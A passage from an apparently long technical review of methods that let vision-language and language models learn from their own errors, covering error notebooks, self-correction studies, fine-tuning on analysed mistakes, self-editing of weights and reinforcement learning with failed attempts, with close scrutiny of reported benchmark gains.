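Between 59% and 93% of the stored notes were visual, but they didn't help more than the logical notes. On MMMU, GPT-4.1 scored 76.6% with visual notes alone, 76.9% with logical notes alone and 77.3% with both. This fits the idea that a written note helps less with perceptual errors than with logical ones, though the analysts may instead have misclassified many errors.

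The attention maps raised GPT-4.1's score on MMMU from 77.3% to 78.2% but lowered its score on MathVision from 54.0% to 50.7%. Bo and colleagues suggest that the maps are too coarse for geometric detail.

The benefit of the notes also depended on which test they came from. The 8B model averaged 67.4% with notes from only the other five tests, 67.6% with no notes and 69.3% with notes from the same test. Notes transferred better between maths tests. Accuracy on WeMath, which the system hadn't learned from, rose from 72.5% to 74.6% as notes from four other maths tests accumulated. Notes from WeMath itself gave 73.9%.

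Bo and colleagues also examined 66 MMMU questions that GPT-4.1 got right with the plain prompt and wrong with ViLoMem. In 22 cases, the system had retrieved a visual note that was too generic. In the other 44, it had retrieved nothing, so those answers changed because of the different prompt or random sampling. Some of the improved answers probably changed for the same reasons.

### M2Note: a notebook with an acceptance test

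*M2Note* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends Mistake Notebook Learning to images. It uses the same batches of 16 and the same acceptance test, except that a tie counts as a pass.

M2Note keeps a single notebook for both kinds of error and doesn't store the source images. To retrieve a note, it uses an embedding model that places images and text in the same space. The model turns the new image and question into one vector, which the system compares with the vectors of the written notes. The solver gets at most one note and has to state whether it applies.

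Whether error notes help can depend on what the search embeds. On MMMU, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.1% without a notebook and 68.4% when the search used both the image and the question. With the same embedding model, its score fell below the no-notebook baseline when the search used only the image (66.0%) or only the question (66.2%).

Most of the six sample notes are about interpreting a picture or choosing a method. One, on counting pathogens on leaves, is a warning that several symptom patterns may have the same cause. Another, on retinal photographs, is advice to check that a structure is missing at the exact spot in question. A written rule can plausibly prevent mistakes like these.

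Each cell in the table gives the score without notes and then with them.

| Solver and prompt | Average of six tests | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | 74.3% → 76.2% | 73.2% → 77.3% | 67.1% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step-by-step | 77.6% → 78.4% | 82.9% → 83.9% | 68.8% → 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, plain | 79.5% → 80.7% | 78.0% → 80.0% | 77.9% → 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4, plain | 78.8% → 79.6% | 77.2% → 78.0% | 77.1% → 77.9% |

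For the 8B model, asking for step-by-step reasoning gained 3.3 points on average, more than the 1.9 points from the notes. Adding notes to the step-by-step prompt gained another 0.8. The two methods probably overlap because the plain prompt asks only for the correct option, while the prompt with a note makes the solver discuss the note before answering. Some of the benefit of the notes may therefore come from the extra reasoning. Li and colleagues don't report step-by-step results for the two stronger models, so extra reasoning may also explain some of the gains there.

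The gains for the stronger models are also small compared with the variation between runs. Qwen3-VL-Plus with notes has an MMMU score of 79.3% in the main results and 79.7% in a later comparison. The paper lists the same notebook size, note length and cost for GPT-5.4 as for Qwen3-VL-Plus. Unless that is a copying error, GPT-5.4 may have used Qwen3-VL-Plus's notes.

Only MathVista and MMMU had separate questions for building the notebook (320 and 150, respectively). On MMStar, RealWorldQA, AI2D (school science diagrams) and ChartQA, the system kept updating the notebook while working through the test questions. The paper doesn't make clear whether the verdicts on these four tests came from the answer key or a judge model, or whether the scores count the solver's first answers or its answers on the rerun, after it had notes about those same questions. The MathVista and MMMU results are therefore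 more trustworthy. With step-by-step prompting, the notes added about ten correct answers per 1,000 questions on MathVista and five per 900 on MMMU.

Removing the acceptance test had the clearest effect on MMMU. The 8B model fell from 68.4% to 65.7% and Qwen3-VL-Plus from 79.7% to 77.0%. Both scored lower than they did with no notebook (67.1% and 77.9%). On MathVista, unfiltered notes still helped both models, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did slightly better without the acceptance test. MMMU covers 30 subjects, so a search is probably more likely to retrieve a note that doesn't fit the question.

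Transferring a finished notebook to another model gave mixed results. The 8B model's notes raised Qwen3-VL-Plus's score by 0.7 points on MathVista but lowered it by 1.1 on MMMU. Qwen3-VL-32B improved slightly on both.

These experiments also help separate the effect of who writes the notes from the effect of whose mistakes the notes describe. The table shows the 8B model's scores with three notebooks.

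| Whose failures | Who wrote the notes | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notebook | None | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 78.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.7% | 67.4% |

The stronger analyst added 1.0 and 0.5 points when it wrote about the 8B model's failures. Its notes on its own failures helped the 8B model much less. Notes seem to work best when they address the solver's own mistakes, even if another model writes them. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the acceptance test had also checked the first two notebooks on the 8B model.

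### Finding parts in 3D designs

*Error Notebook-Guided, Training-Free Part Retrieval in 3D CAD Assemblies via Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and Tan, 2025) applies an error notebook to an engineering task. The solver gets a picture of an assembled product and a written requirement, for example that a cylindrical pin must fit into a hole in a flat plate, and has to name the files that contain those parts. A vision-language model first describes each part from its picture, and the solver then works mainly from those descriptions.

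The notebook contains corrected trajectories instead of general rules. Given the solver's reasoning and the correct files, the analyst copies the reasoning up to the first mistake, writes a transition such as "wait, something seems off", and continues to the correct answer. For a new question, the system retrieves the two entries whose written requirements are most similar to the question's, without comparing images.

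On 398 assemblies that people had checked for ambiguity, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 65.1% with the notebook. A simple program that removes entries without a valid final answer brought it to 66.8%. Voting over five attempts without the notebook reached only 54.8%, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. Accuracy with two invented examples was 37.7%.

Liu and colleagues also tested what amounts to a label-only baseline, in which the examples contained the question and its correct answer but no reasoning or error analysis.

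| Examples in the input | Correct answers only | With corrected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3% | 67.8% |
| 5 | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| 10 | 70.4% | 68.8% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 71.1% |
| 50 | 72.9% | 68.1% |

The answers alone did better in four of the five comparisons, so the error analysis contributed little overall.

The way the team built the dataset may explain this. GPT-4o wrote each requirement by choosing two parts and describing how they fit together, and those two parts became the correct answer. On the full dataset, without the notebook, the solver found 41% of the correct parts, although about 77% of the parts it named were correct. With the notebook, both figures were close to 69%. Without it, the solver had apparently often named one part when the answer key listed two. A correct answer shows that two parts are expected just as well as a corrected trajectory does.

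Corrected reasoning may help more with complicated assemblies. For the 34 assemblies with 20 to 50 parts, 20 examples with reasoning gave 52.9%, compared with 38.2% for answers alone. But that is a difference of only five assemblies, and on the larger unchecked dataset the difference was four of 118.

Qwen2-VL-2B, a very small model, improved from 1.5% to 10.8% with a notebook it had written itself, and to 14.6% with one that the stronger GPT-4o had written from its own attempts.

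### Whether models notice their own misperceptions

All three notebook systems used an answer key to judge at least some of the model's answers. Without a key, a model has to detect its own misreadings of an image, and the evidence so far suggests that it usually doesn't.

In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) had models check 1,645 answers to questions about images, step by step, and then correct them. People had marked and explained the errors in advance. GPT-4o's critiques scored 55.7 out of 100 on reasoning tasks and 46.8 on perception tasks, while human experts scored 84.6 and 88.5. Even on the reasoning tasks, misperception contributed to 60% of the faulty critiques the team examined by hand.

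The models were also too ready to accept an answer. LLaVA-v1.6-34B judged only 5.7% of the answers wrong, when about 30% of them were.

Wu and colleagues measured correction as the share of wrong answers that a model fixed minus the share of right answers that it made wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.2 with the human explanations and 28.8 with its own, and nine other models scored below zero with their own. Part of this gap may come from human explanations that reveal the answer, for example by saying that a bar shows 40, not 50. The answers came from seven models, so the critics were mostly checking other models' work.

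LookBack breaks each reasoning step into claims, turns them into questions, and has the model answer each question from the image before judging the step. If a step includes the claim that a toilet is behind a cat, the model first answers whether it is. LookBack raised GPT-4o's correction score from 28.8 to 34.9 and InternVL2-26B's criticism score on perception tasks from 15.0 to 37.2. These are 2024 models, but the method is still sensible because it makes the model return to the image instead of rereading its own description.

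Newer studies, though mostly of small models, have found the same weakness. In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) put an error into one reasoning step and let the model continue. On MathVista, LLaVA-CoT and VL-Rethinker then used a word such as "wait" or "check" in only about 10% of cases. When they did, they reached the right answer 28% and 64% of the time, respectively. Text-only reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have recovered from planted errors far more often.

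A model can appear to correct an error without looking at the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes how a model given misleading reasoning may reject it because a kite is usually high in the sky and so unlikely to be below a volleyball. This can fail when the image shows a kite on the ground.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, tested whether a model can use a picture of its own mistake. Qwen3-VL-4B drew a box around an object that matched a description, saw the box on the image, and revised it twice. After training for this task, the model scored 82.0% when the best of its three boxes was counted for each image, compared with 79.6% for the original model's single attempt. Choosing the best box requires knowing the correct answer.

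| How the system chooses the box | After supervised training | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Box the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Best box according to the answer key | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Without the key, the best policy was to keep the first box. The model's confidence correlated at only about 0.22 with how well a box matched the object.

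Tripathy and Krishnan then drew the correct box on the image and asked the model to revise its answer. This fixed 14% to 18% of the wrong first answers, compared with 11% to 13% when the image showed the model's own box. The model evidently made little use of the drawing, which may also help explain why ViLoMem's attention maps gave uneven results. The study covers only one 4-billion-parameter model and one task, and larger models may read such drawings better.

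Training can improve self-correction somewhat. Ding and Zhang trained an 11-billion-parameter model on 20,000 annotated examples, and then on its own corrections, to revise the faulty part of a trajectory. Across eight tests, three rounds of self-correction raised the model's average score from 64.1 to 65.4, while two comparable models without this training lost 0.1 and 0.2 points. Voting over eight fresh answers scored 65.1, which was 0.3 points lower than self-correction, and took twice as long.

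On MathVista, self-correction alone raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.0% to 54.0%. When a separate model checked each answer, passed on its criticism and stopped the process once it judged an answer correct, accuracy reached 55.9% and computing time fell by about a third.

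## Fine-tuning a model on its analysed mistakes

An error note helps only if the system retrieves it for the right question, and the system has to load it again in every new session. Developers can avoid both problems by training the model on the lesson instead.

### What training on a lesson involves

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For an example made up of tokens p₁, p₂ and so on, it adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

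L = −Σₜ log P(pₜ | p₁ … pₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives each token a high probability after the tokens before it. Whether the text is true makes no difference. If we fine-tune a model on the trajectory that ends in 30%, it becomes more likely to answer 30%. A training set built from mistakes therefore needs some way to stop the model from learning the mistakes themselves. (Reinforcement learning also changes the weights after failures, but through rewards instead of written lessons.)

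Limited input length, a common argument for training, matters only if the system puts every lesson into the input at once. Kansal and colleagues had a model write short lessons about 101 failed GAIA tasks. Together, the lessons came to about 362,000 tokens, more than the model's limit of 262,144. But the lessons from one failure averaged about 3,600 tokens, under 2% of the limit, so a notebook with good retrieval can supply lessons from several failures and stay well within it.

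Training takes more computation than saving a text file, and it can damage the model's other abilities. This damage, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because new examples change weights that the model also uses for other questions. For example, a model that trains heavily on multiplying the remaining fractions might start multiplying a tip and a tax on the same bill instead of adding them. Developers can delete a bad note, but to remove a bad lesson from retrained weights they usually have to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

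### Corrections written by GPT-4

An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, fine-tuned models on analysed mistakes, a method they call LEMA. Several models, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, answered training questions, mostly in maths. Given the question and a wrong solution, GPT-4 then identified the wrong step, explained the error and wrote a corrected solution. The team didn't give GPT-4 the correct answer, but kept a correction only if its final answer matched it.

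During fine-tuning, the model is given the question and the wrong solution and learns to produce the correction. On the discount question, the input would include the step that adds 20 and 10, and the output would explain why that step is wrong and work through to 28%. When people checked 50 of GPT-4's corrections, 46 had the right step and a reasonable explanation.

The team fine-tuned five open models on these corrections as well as the usual correct solutions, then ran each model on five tests. Adding the corrections raised accuracy in all 25 comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on school maths rose from 81.4% to 83.5%.

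The models with corrections also had more examples to train on, about 45,000 instead of 32,000. An and colleagues therefore built a fairer baseline by removing the wrong solution and the explanation from each correction, leaving only the corrected solution. With equal numbers of examples, the full corrections still did better for four of the five models on school maths. With equal numbers of training tokens, LLaMA-2-70B scored 83.5% with corrections and 82.1% without, and the 13B model scored 65.7% and 64.2%. Each gap is under 20 questions out of 1,319, and the team reported the best of 20 saved versions of each model, so luck may explain part of the difference.

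Still, this is decent evidence that an analysed mistake can teach a model something that the corrected solution alone doesn't. The experiment can't show whether the model learned from the explanation or just from the wrong solution. The analyses weren't self-generated either, because GPT-4 wrote them, often about other models' mistakes.

The team also had GPT-4 write new questions modelled on those in the correction data, which raised LLaMA-2-70B's score on competition maths from 25.0% to 29.3%. As they added more of these questions, accuracy rose clearly when they trained all the weights but only slightly when they trained adapters, perhaps because adapters have limited capacity.

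### Marking reasoning as right or wrong

In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) collected more than half a million questions in a dataset called CoTErrorSet. Each question comes with a correct solution, a wrong one from Google's PaLM 2, and PaLM 2's explanation of its own mistake, generated with access to the correct answer. The team didn't fine-tune any model on these explanations.

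Instead, they fine-tuned two small Flan-T5 models on the right and wrong solutions, each with a prefix marking it as correct or incorrect. The prefix lets a model learn from bad reasoning without producing it by default, because bad reasoning becomes more likely only after the "incorrect" marker. They trained the comparison models on correct solutions alone.

| Model and test | Correct solutions only | Right and wrong solutions, marked |
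|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters, school maths | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| 780 million parameters, MathQA | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| 780 million parameters, AQuA | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 billion parameters, school maths | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, MathQA | 47.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, AQuA | 17.8% | 21.0% |

AQuA's questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the gains there are weak evidence. The gains on MathQA are larger and more convincing, though the models trained with marked mistakes probably also had more text to train on. The method needs only solutions marked right or wrong. Flan-T5 learned from another model's mistakes without any explanation of them.

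The explanations may not have been very useful. In one example, PaLM 2 was asked which meridian crosses a list of continents and oceans, and it chose the 180th. Its explanation was that this meridian runs mainly through the Pacific, followed by advice to fact-check educational content, which wouldn't help with any other question. The explanation also assumes that the answer key is correct, although the key's answer, the Cimarron meridian, is a surveyors' line in Oklahoma.

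Tong and colleagues also put PaLM 2's error types and explanations into its prompt when it rechecked its answers. Its score on school maths fell from 64.3% to 62.7%, then rose to 65.7% when they added the correct solutions. The explanations showed no sign of helping on their own, though the differences are small.

### A mistake log without words

Zou, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Copilot*, record mistakes as numbers instead of text. While a model fine-tunes on correct solutions, a "mistake log" stores the input, the model's hidden states (the vectors that each layer computes for each token) and the error at every token. The error at token i is:

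ℓᵢ = pᵢ − p̂ᵢ

Here p̂ᵢ is the model's list of probabilities for all possible next tokens, and pᵢ assigns a probability of 1 to the token in the correct solution. Suppose the correct next token is "28", and the model assigns 0.3 to "28", 0.6 to "30" and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. The error is then +0.7 for "28", −0.6 for "30" and −0.1 for the rest combined.

A second model, the Copilot, trains alongside the first. It reads the first model's hidden states and its errors on earlier tokens, and learns to predict the next error, fᵢ. On new questions there is no correct solution to compare with, so the Copilot uses its own predictions of the earlier errors. The system then adds the predicted error to the first model's probabilities:

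p̃ᵢ = p̂ᵢ + λfᵢ

λ sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. With λ = 1, if the Copilot predicts +0.5 for "28", −0.45 for "30" and −0.05 for the rest, the new probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and "28" becomes the most likely answer. Even an inexact prediction moves the probabilities closer to the correct ones, in squared distance, whenever λ‖fᵢ‖² < 2fᵢ·ℓᵢ. This holds when the predicted error fᵢ points in roughly the same direction as the real error ℓᵢ and λ isn't too large.

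Zou and colleagues report gains of up to 34.5% across 12 tests of commonsense, arithmetic and product recommendation, but this maximum doesn't show how large the typical gain was. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a Copilot beat the 14-billion-parameter version, although together they had 4 billion fewer parameters in total.

The method needs a label for every token, which is far more outside information than a mark or a final answer. It also logs harmless differences in wording as mistakes, such as when the model would have written "take" where the reference solution has "multiply". The Copilot can pick up a regular habit of the model's, such as leaning towards "30", but it gives no reason that a person could check or apply elsewhere.

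### Self-Direction: one adapter for each failure

Kansal and colleagues' Self-Direction system comes closest to fine-tuning on self-generated error analysis. The same model fails a task, writes lessons from the failure and learns from them, without ever seeing the correct answer. CoMem also trains an adapter on failures, but only to predict mistakes for the solver to read. Self-Direction handles each failed task in five steps.

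1. Verdict: an outside check finds that the attempt failed. The system gives the model only a general reason, such as a wrong answer or too many steps.
2. Analysis: the model reads the task, the reason, its available tools and a shortened trajectory. It writes up to 24 short lessons, each an instruction with a good response. The prompt forbids giving away the answer to the task.
3. Training: the system trains an adapter on the lessons, provided at least eight are valid.
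4. Retry: the model attempts the task again with the adapter loaded.
5. Last attempt: if the retry fails, the system removes the adapter and lets the original model try once more, with a note that its earlier answer was wrong.

In one GAIA task, the model had to list a pie's filling ingredients from a recording. It wrote "lemon juice" where the recording had "freshly squeezed lemon juice". Its lessons covered related tasks, such as listing only the dry ingredients from another baking recording, and the retry succeeded.

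An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

A 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix W has 25 million numbers. The adapter's two smaller matrices, B and A, have 160,000 in total at the rank of 16 that the team chose. The system builds A from the strongest directions in W and keeps it fixed. It trains only B, which starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect before training. Writing the lessons takes about seven minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and training takes another 81 seconds. Each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes.

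When the model fails a new task, a router compares the task's description with those of the tasks for which the stored adapters were trained. If one of those tasks is similar enough, the system loads its adapter instead of training a new one. The first attempt always uses the original model, so a bad adapter can only harm retries. But the adapters also can't improve the first attempt, and for every new task the system needs an outside source to judge whether that attempt failed before it can use what it has learned.

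The table compares Self-Direction with plain retrying. Self-Direction also makes up to three attempts per task. Claw-Eval has office tasks such as handling email and calendars, Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, and MiniWoB++ has browser tasks.

| Test | First attempt | At least one success in three plain attempts | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.8% | 49.7% | 55.8% |
| Claw-Eval | 64.4% | 73.9% | 73.3% |
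| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| MiniWoB++ | 42% | 55% | 54% |

Self-Direction has a clear advantage over retrying only on GAIA. Of the 101 GAIA tasks the model failed at first, two more plain attempts solved 18 (the 10.9-point gain), while an attempt with an adapter followed by a plain one solved 28. On the other three tests, Self-Direction did about as well as three plain attempts, although it also came out ahead on Claw-Eval in the team's own comparison at similar numbers of attempts. These attempt counts exclude the time spent writing lessons and training.

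On GAIA, the team also tried several ways of using the lessons besides putting reflections in the input. The table shows the share of failed tasks that each version solved.

| Version | Failed tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Self-Direction, including the last plain attempt | 27.7% |
| Adapters with a random starting matrix | 22.2% |
| Lessons in a shared skills file | 18.1% |
| One adapter trained on all the lessons | 16.7% |
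| The least similar adapter | 9.6% |

Excluding the seven tasks solved in the last plain attempt, the adapters solved 21 of the 101, or 20.8%, which is less than three percentage points above the skills file. The comparison is rough because the percentages for the other versions don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 101, so the team must have tested them on different sets of failures.

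The least similar adapter, in the bottom row, came from the same kind of training but carried the wrong lesson, and it did worse than a plain second attempt. This suggests that the content of the lesson matters, and that retrieving a badly matched lesson is worse than retrieving none. The single adapter's poor result fits An and colleagues' finding that adapters have limited capacity, although quadrupling its thickness lowered the result further, to 14.6%.

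The model might also solve a previously failed task by luck when it retries. Kansal and colleagues tested this by running the model three times on each of 185 tasks it had failed before, with up to two attempts per run. With stored adapters, it solved 35 tasks in all three runs, compared with 18 by plain retrying. Most of the difference came from GAIA (20 tasks against 7), while the difference on Terminal-Bench was one task. This is good evidence that a lesson lasts, at least on the task that produced it.

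### Do the adapters help on new tasks?

In the first transfer test, the model worked through all of GAIA in random order and could keep only three adapters. Its success rate rose from 36.4% to 52.7%, a gain of 27 tasks. But much of this gain probably came from the last plain attempt. Across three versions of the experiment, the system tried stored adapters on 282 later failures and solved only 41 (14.5%). At that rate, stored adapters would account for about 15 of the 27 tasks.

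The second test used 28 adapters trained on failures from GAIA's easiest level. On 86 tasks from the next level, they raised the number solved from 35 to 44, while two plain attempts reached 37. This is the best evidence of transfer, though the last plain attempt may account for some of the nine extra tasks. In the third test, three adapters trained on Claw-Eval's operations tasks solved three of the six workflow tasks that the model had failed.

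The useful lessons seem to be about procedure. One adapter came from a failed attempt to count publications in researchers' online records. It later helped the model count the revisions of a Wikipedia page correctly, because both tasks require going through every page of a long history. The adapter didn't fix the original failure, so an acceptance test based on that failure would have rejected it, yet under the loosest matching rule it led to 14 later successes.

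### Models that edit their own weights

In all these methods, a training algorithm decides how each weight changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had a model choose the changes. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers to 256 practice maths problems and let it write code to read and change a copy of its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and original weights on the same problems. The software blocked it from using ordinary training.

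The software tested each edit on 256 other problems that the model couldn't see, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it. Mistake Notebook Learning lacks a separate validation set like these problems.

The model concluded that it was failing to finish its answers. In one session, 80.5% of its practice answers hit the token limit, but 96% of those it completed were right, so it judged its reasoning sound but too long. In other answers, it reached the result and then repeated sentences such as "I will write it out" until the tokens ran out. This diagnosis was correct, but the problem was easier to diagnose than to fix, because the report at the start of each session already listed the share of unfinished answers and the accuracy of the finished ones.

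In the most successful session, the model changed one setting in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's explanation, this made the layers forget faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. On 490 unseen problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Most of the 6.6-point gain probably came from finishing more answers. A higher token limit might recover some of the same answers, but every long answer would then take more compute.

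This was the best of eight sessions. The model withdrew in five, and its other two edits gained 4.0 and 0.5 points. Each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions, but that pattern depends on the order in which the three successful sessions happened to come. Smaller models in the same family did worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

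A separate experiment tested the model's diagnosis more directly. The team overwrote part of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The undamaged model examined the copy's weights, found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, along with those in 19 other matrices. This brought the copy to 33.0%. The changes to the other 19 matrices made the repair worse. When the team applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy reached 55.0%, close to the original's 58.5%.

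A model can also improve itself without understanding the changes it makes. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B propose edits to its own weights, and a program kept those that raised its score on practice questions. The best resulting model scored 62.2% on school maths, up from 11.8%. But when the program listed the layers in order, 62% of the edits went to the first one.

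The explanations were often nonsense. The model described one of the most successful edits as undoing a multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied the weights by that number again. The entire explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a maths answer.

Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed edits at random. In one version of the experiment, the best random search scored 32.8% on school maths and the best self-edited model scored 31.9%. On competition maths, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement until it had about 70% more tries, and then reached 13.6%. Much of the improvement therefore came from testing many edits and keeping the ones that worked. The 27-billion-parameter model's diagnosis may have contributed more, because it based its edits on measurements of its own hidden states.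 A random search with the same number of tests would show how much.

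## Using failed attempts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only an automatic check of the final answer, whereas fine-tuning needs a text for the model to imitate. Training makes attempts that pass the check more likely and those that fail less likely. Failed attempts therefore already affect the weights, but in the most common algorithm only when another attempt at the same question succeeds.

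### Why a question that always fails teaches nothing

GRPO draws a group of attempts at each question and compares them with one another. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. An advantage further from zero produces a larger update.

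If all eight attempts at the discount question fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. If two of the eight are correct instead, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a failed attempt multiplies correctly to get 0.72 but then answers 72%, GRPO also makes the correct multiplication less likely.

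Groups of attempts with no success are common on hard questions. A solver with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time. Sampling eight more attempts lowers that to 44% but takes twice the compute.

### Listing the wrong answers

In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the extra attempts more useful by showing the model its earlier wrong answers. Their method, LTE, does this when all eight attempts at a question fail.

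1. The system collects the final answers, such as 30% and 72%.
2. It puts them in the prompt as answers to avoid and draws eight new attempts. If some earlier attempts ran into the length limit, the prompt also asks for concise thinking. If all of them did, there are no answers to list, and the prompt asks only for concision.
3. Each correct new attempt replaces a randomly chosen failure, so the group still has eight members.
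4. GRPO trains on the new group as though the model had seen only the question.

Suppose a solver tries a problem 100 times and answers "30%" in 90 attempts, "28%" in five and "72%" in the other five. If the hint stops it from answering "30%" and changes nothing else, it will answer "28%" half the time. On a multiple-choice question, such a hint could almost reveal the answer, but most maths problems have too many possible answers for elimination alone to work.

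The last step creates a mismatch, because the model wrote the new attempts with the hint in its input and has to learn to produce them without it. The usual correction is to weight each token by a ratio:

r = P(token | question) / P(token | hint, question)

If a token had a probability of 0.60 with the hint and 0.15 without it, r is 0.25, and weighting by r would make the token count a quarter as much. LTE instead uses r / (r + 0.1), which gives relatively more weight to tokens that the model would rarely write without the hint.

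In practice, Tang and colleagues set the ratio's denominator to 1 to save computation. In the example, r becomes 0.15 no matter how likely the token was with the hint, so r no longer measures the mismatch. Treating hinted attempts differently still seems to help a little. When the team trained on them as ordinary attempts, the average score of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, fell by 1.5 points.

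The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base on six maths tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right.

| Training method | Average Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 30.39% |
| GRPO | 43.99% |
| GRPO with extra attempts, no hint | 41.72% |
| Extra attempts, asked only to be concise | 44.47% |
| Extra attempts, given only the wrong answers | 47.19% |
| LTE, with both hints | 49.01% |

LTE scored 5.02 points higher than GRPO and 7.29 higher than extra attempts with no hint. The model had no hints during these tests, so the gain was in its weights. The share of questions it solved at least once in 4 or 16 attempts, depending on the test, rose even more, from 56.8% with GRPO to 66.8% with LTE. LTE takes about 30% longer to train than GRPO, but it kept most of its lead when limited to the same training time.

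These averages are less reliable than they seem. Two-thirds of the 5.02-point gain comes from two contests with 30 problems each, while the gain on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, was 1.15 points. Extra attempts without a hint lowered the 8B model's score by 2.3 points but raised the 4B model's by 1.7. It's hard to see why they would harm only the larger model, so differences of about two points may be due to chance. LTE beat both alternatives with the 4B model too, by 4.9 and 3.2 points.

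The hints in LTE list wrong answers without explaining why they are wrong. On the discount question, the hint would list 30% and 72% without mentioning that the percentages apply to different amounts. The result therefore shows that remembering failures is useful, but not that analysing them helps. It also provides a baseline for methods that use written reasons, which should do better than a bare list of wrong answers. No such comparison is reported for the methods below.

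### A diagnosis from a larger model

The system in *MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does write down why attempts failed. The solver makes four attempts at each question. If all four fail, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, receives them along with the question and the correct answer. It writes a short diagnosis of what the attempts got wrong, then turns the diagnosis into a hint that shouldn't reveal the answer. It also checks the hint and rewrites it if it is too vague. The solver then makes new attempts with the hint above the question.

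One example is a yes-or-no question about whether a set of numbers can have one technical property but not another. The solver answered "no" in all four attempts. The diagnosis was that it had confused the two properties, and with a hint based on that diagnosis, it answered "yes" in several new attempts. But there were only two possible answers, so a note that "no" was wrong would have been enough to get it to answer "yes".

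MENTOR keeps the hint in the prompt during training. This avoids LTE's mismatch, but the solver practises with help that it won't have later.

Yue and colleagues removed parts of the system while training Qwen3-4B on maths.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 79.65% |
| GRPO | 82.76% |
| MENTOR | 87.71% |
| MENTOR without the diagnosis | 83.21% |
| MENTOR with the raw diagnosis as the hint | 83.04% |
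| MENTOR without the checks on hints | 85.43% |

Removing the diagnosis lowered the score by 4.5 points, nearly all of MENTOR's gain over GRPO. The drop is surprisingly large, because the larger model still had access to the failed attempts when it wrote the hint. Giving the solver only the raw diagnosis worked no better, so the solver seems to need advice on what to do as well as a description of its mistake.

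However, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, writes the diagnosis, so the analysis isn't self-generated. That model is eight times the size of the solver and has seen the correct answer. Its extra knowledge can't fully explain MENTOR's advantage, because the same model also wrote the hints for the rival methods, the best of which reached 83.8%. But most of the average comes from 2,500 questions in the same collection as the training questions, where MENTOR scored 92.0% and GRPO 85.8%. On MATH-500, MENTOR's lead was 0.2 points, or one question.

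### Reflections that the model writes itself

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The two can have the same weights if the teacher has extra text in its input, such as an error message or a reflection. With that text, the model should answer better than from the question alone. Training then teaches it to give the better answer without the extra text.

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with reflections, using the same model in every role. A round on the discount question might go like this.

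1. The model answers 30%, and the checker returns "wrong" with a reward of 0.
2. The model reads its attempt and the feedback, and writes that the second discount applies to the reduced price.
3. It reads the question and this reflection, and answers 28%, for a reward of 1.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which earns the same reward as the attempt that followed it.
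5. The model also trains to write the successful attempt from the question alone.

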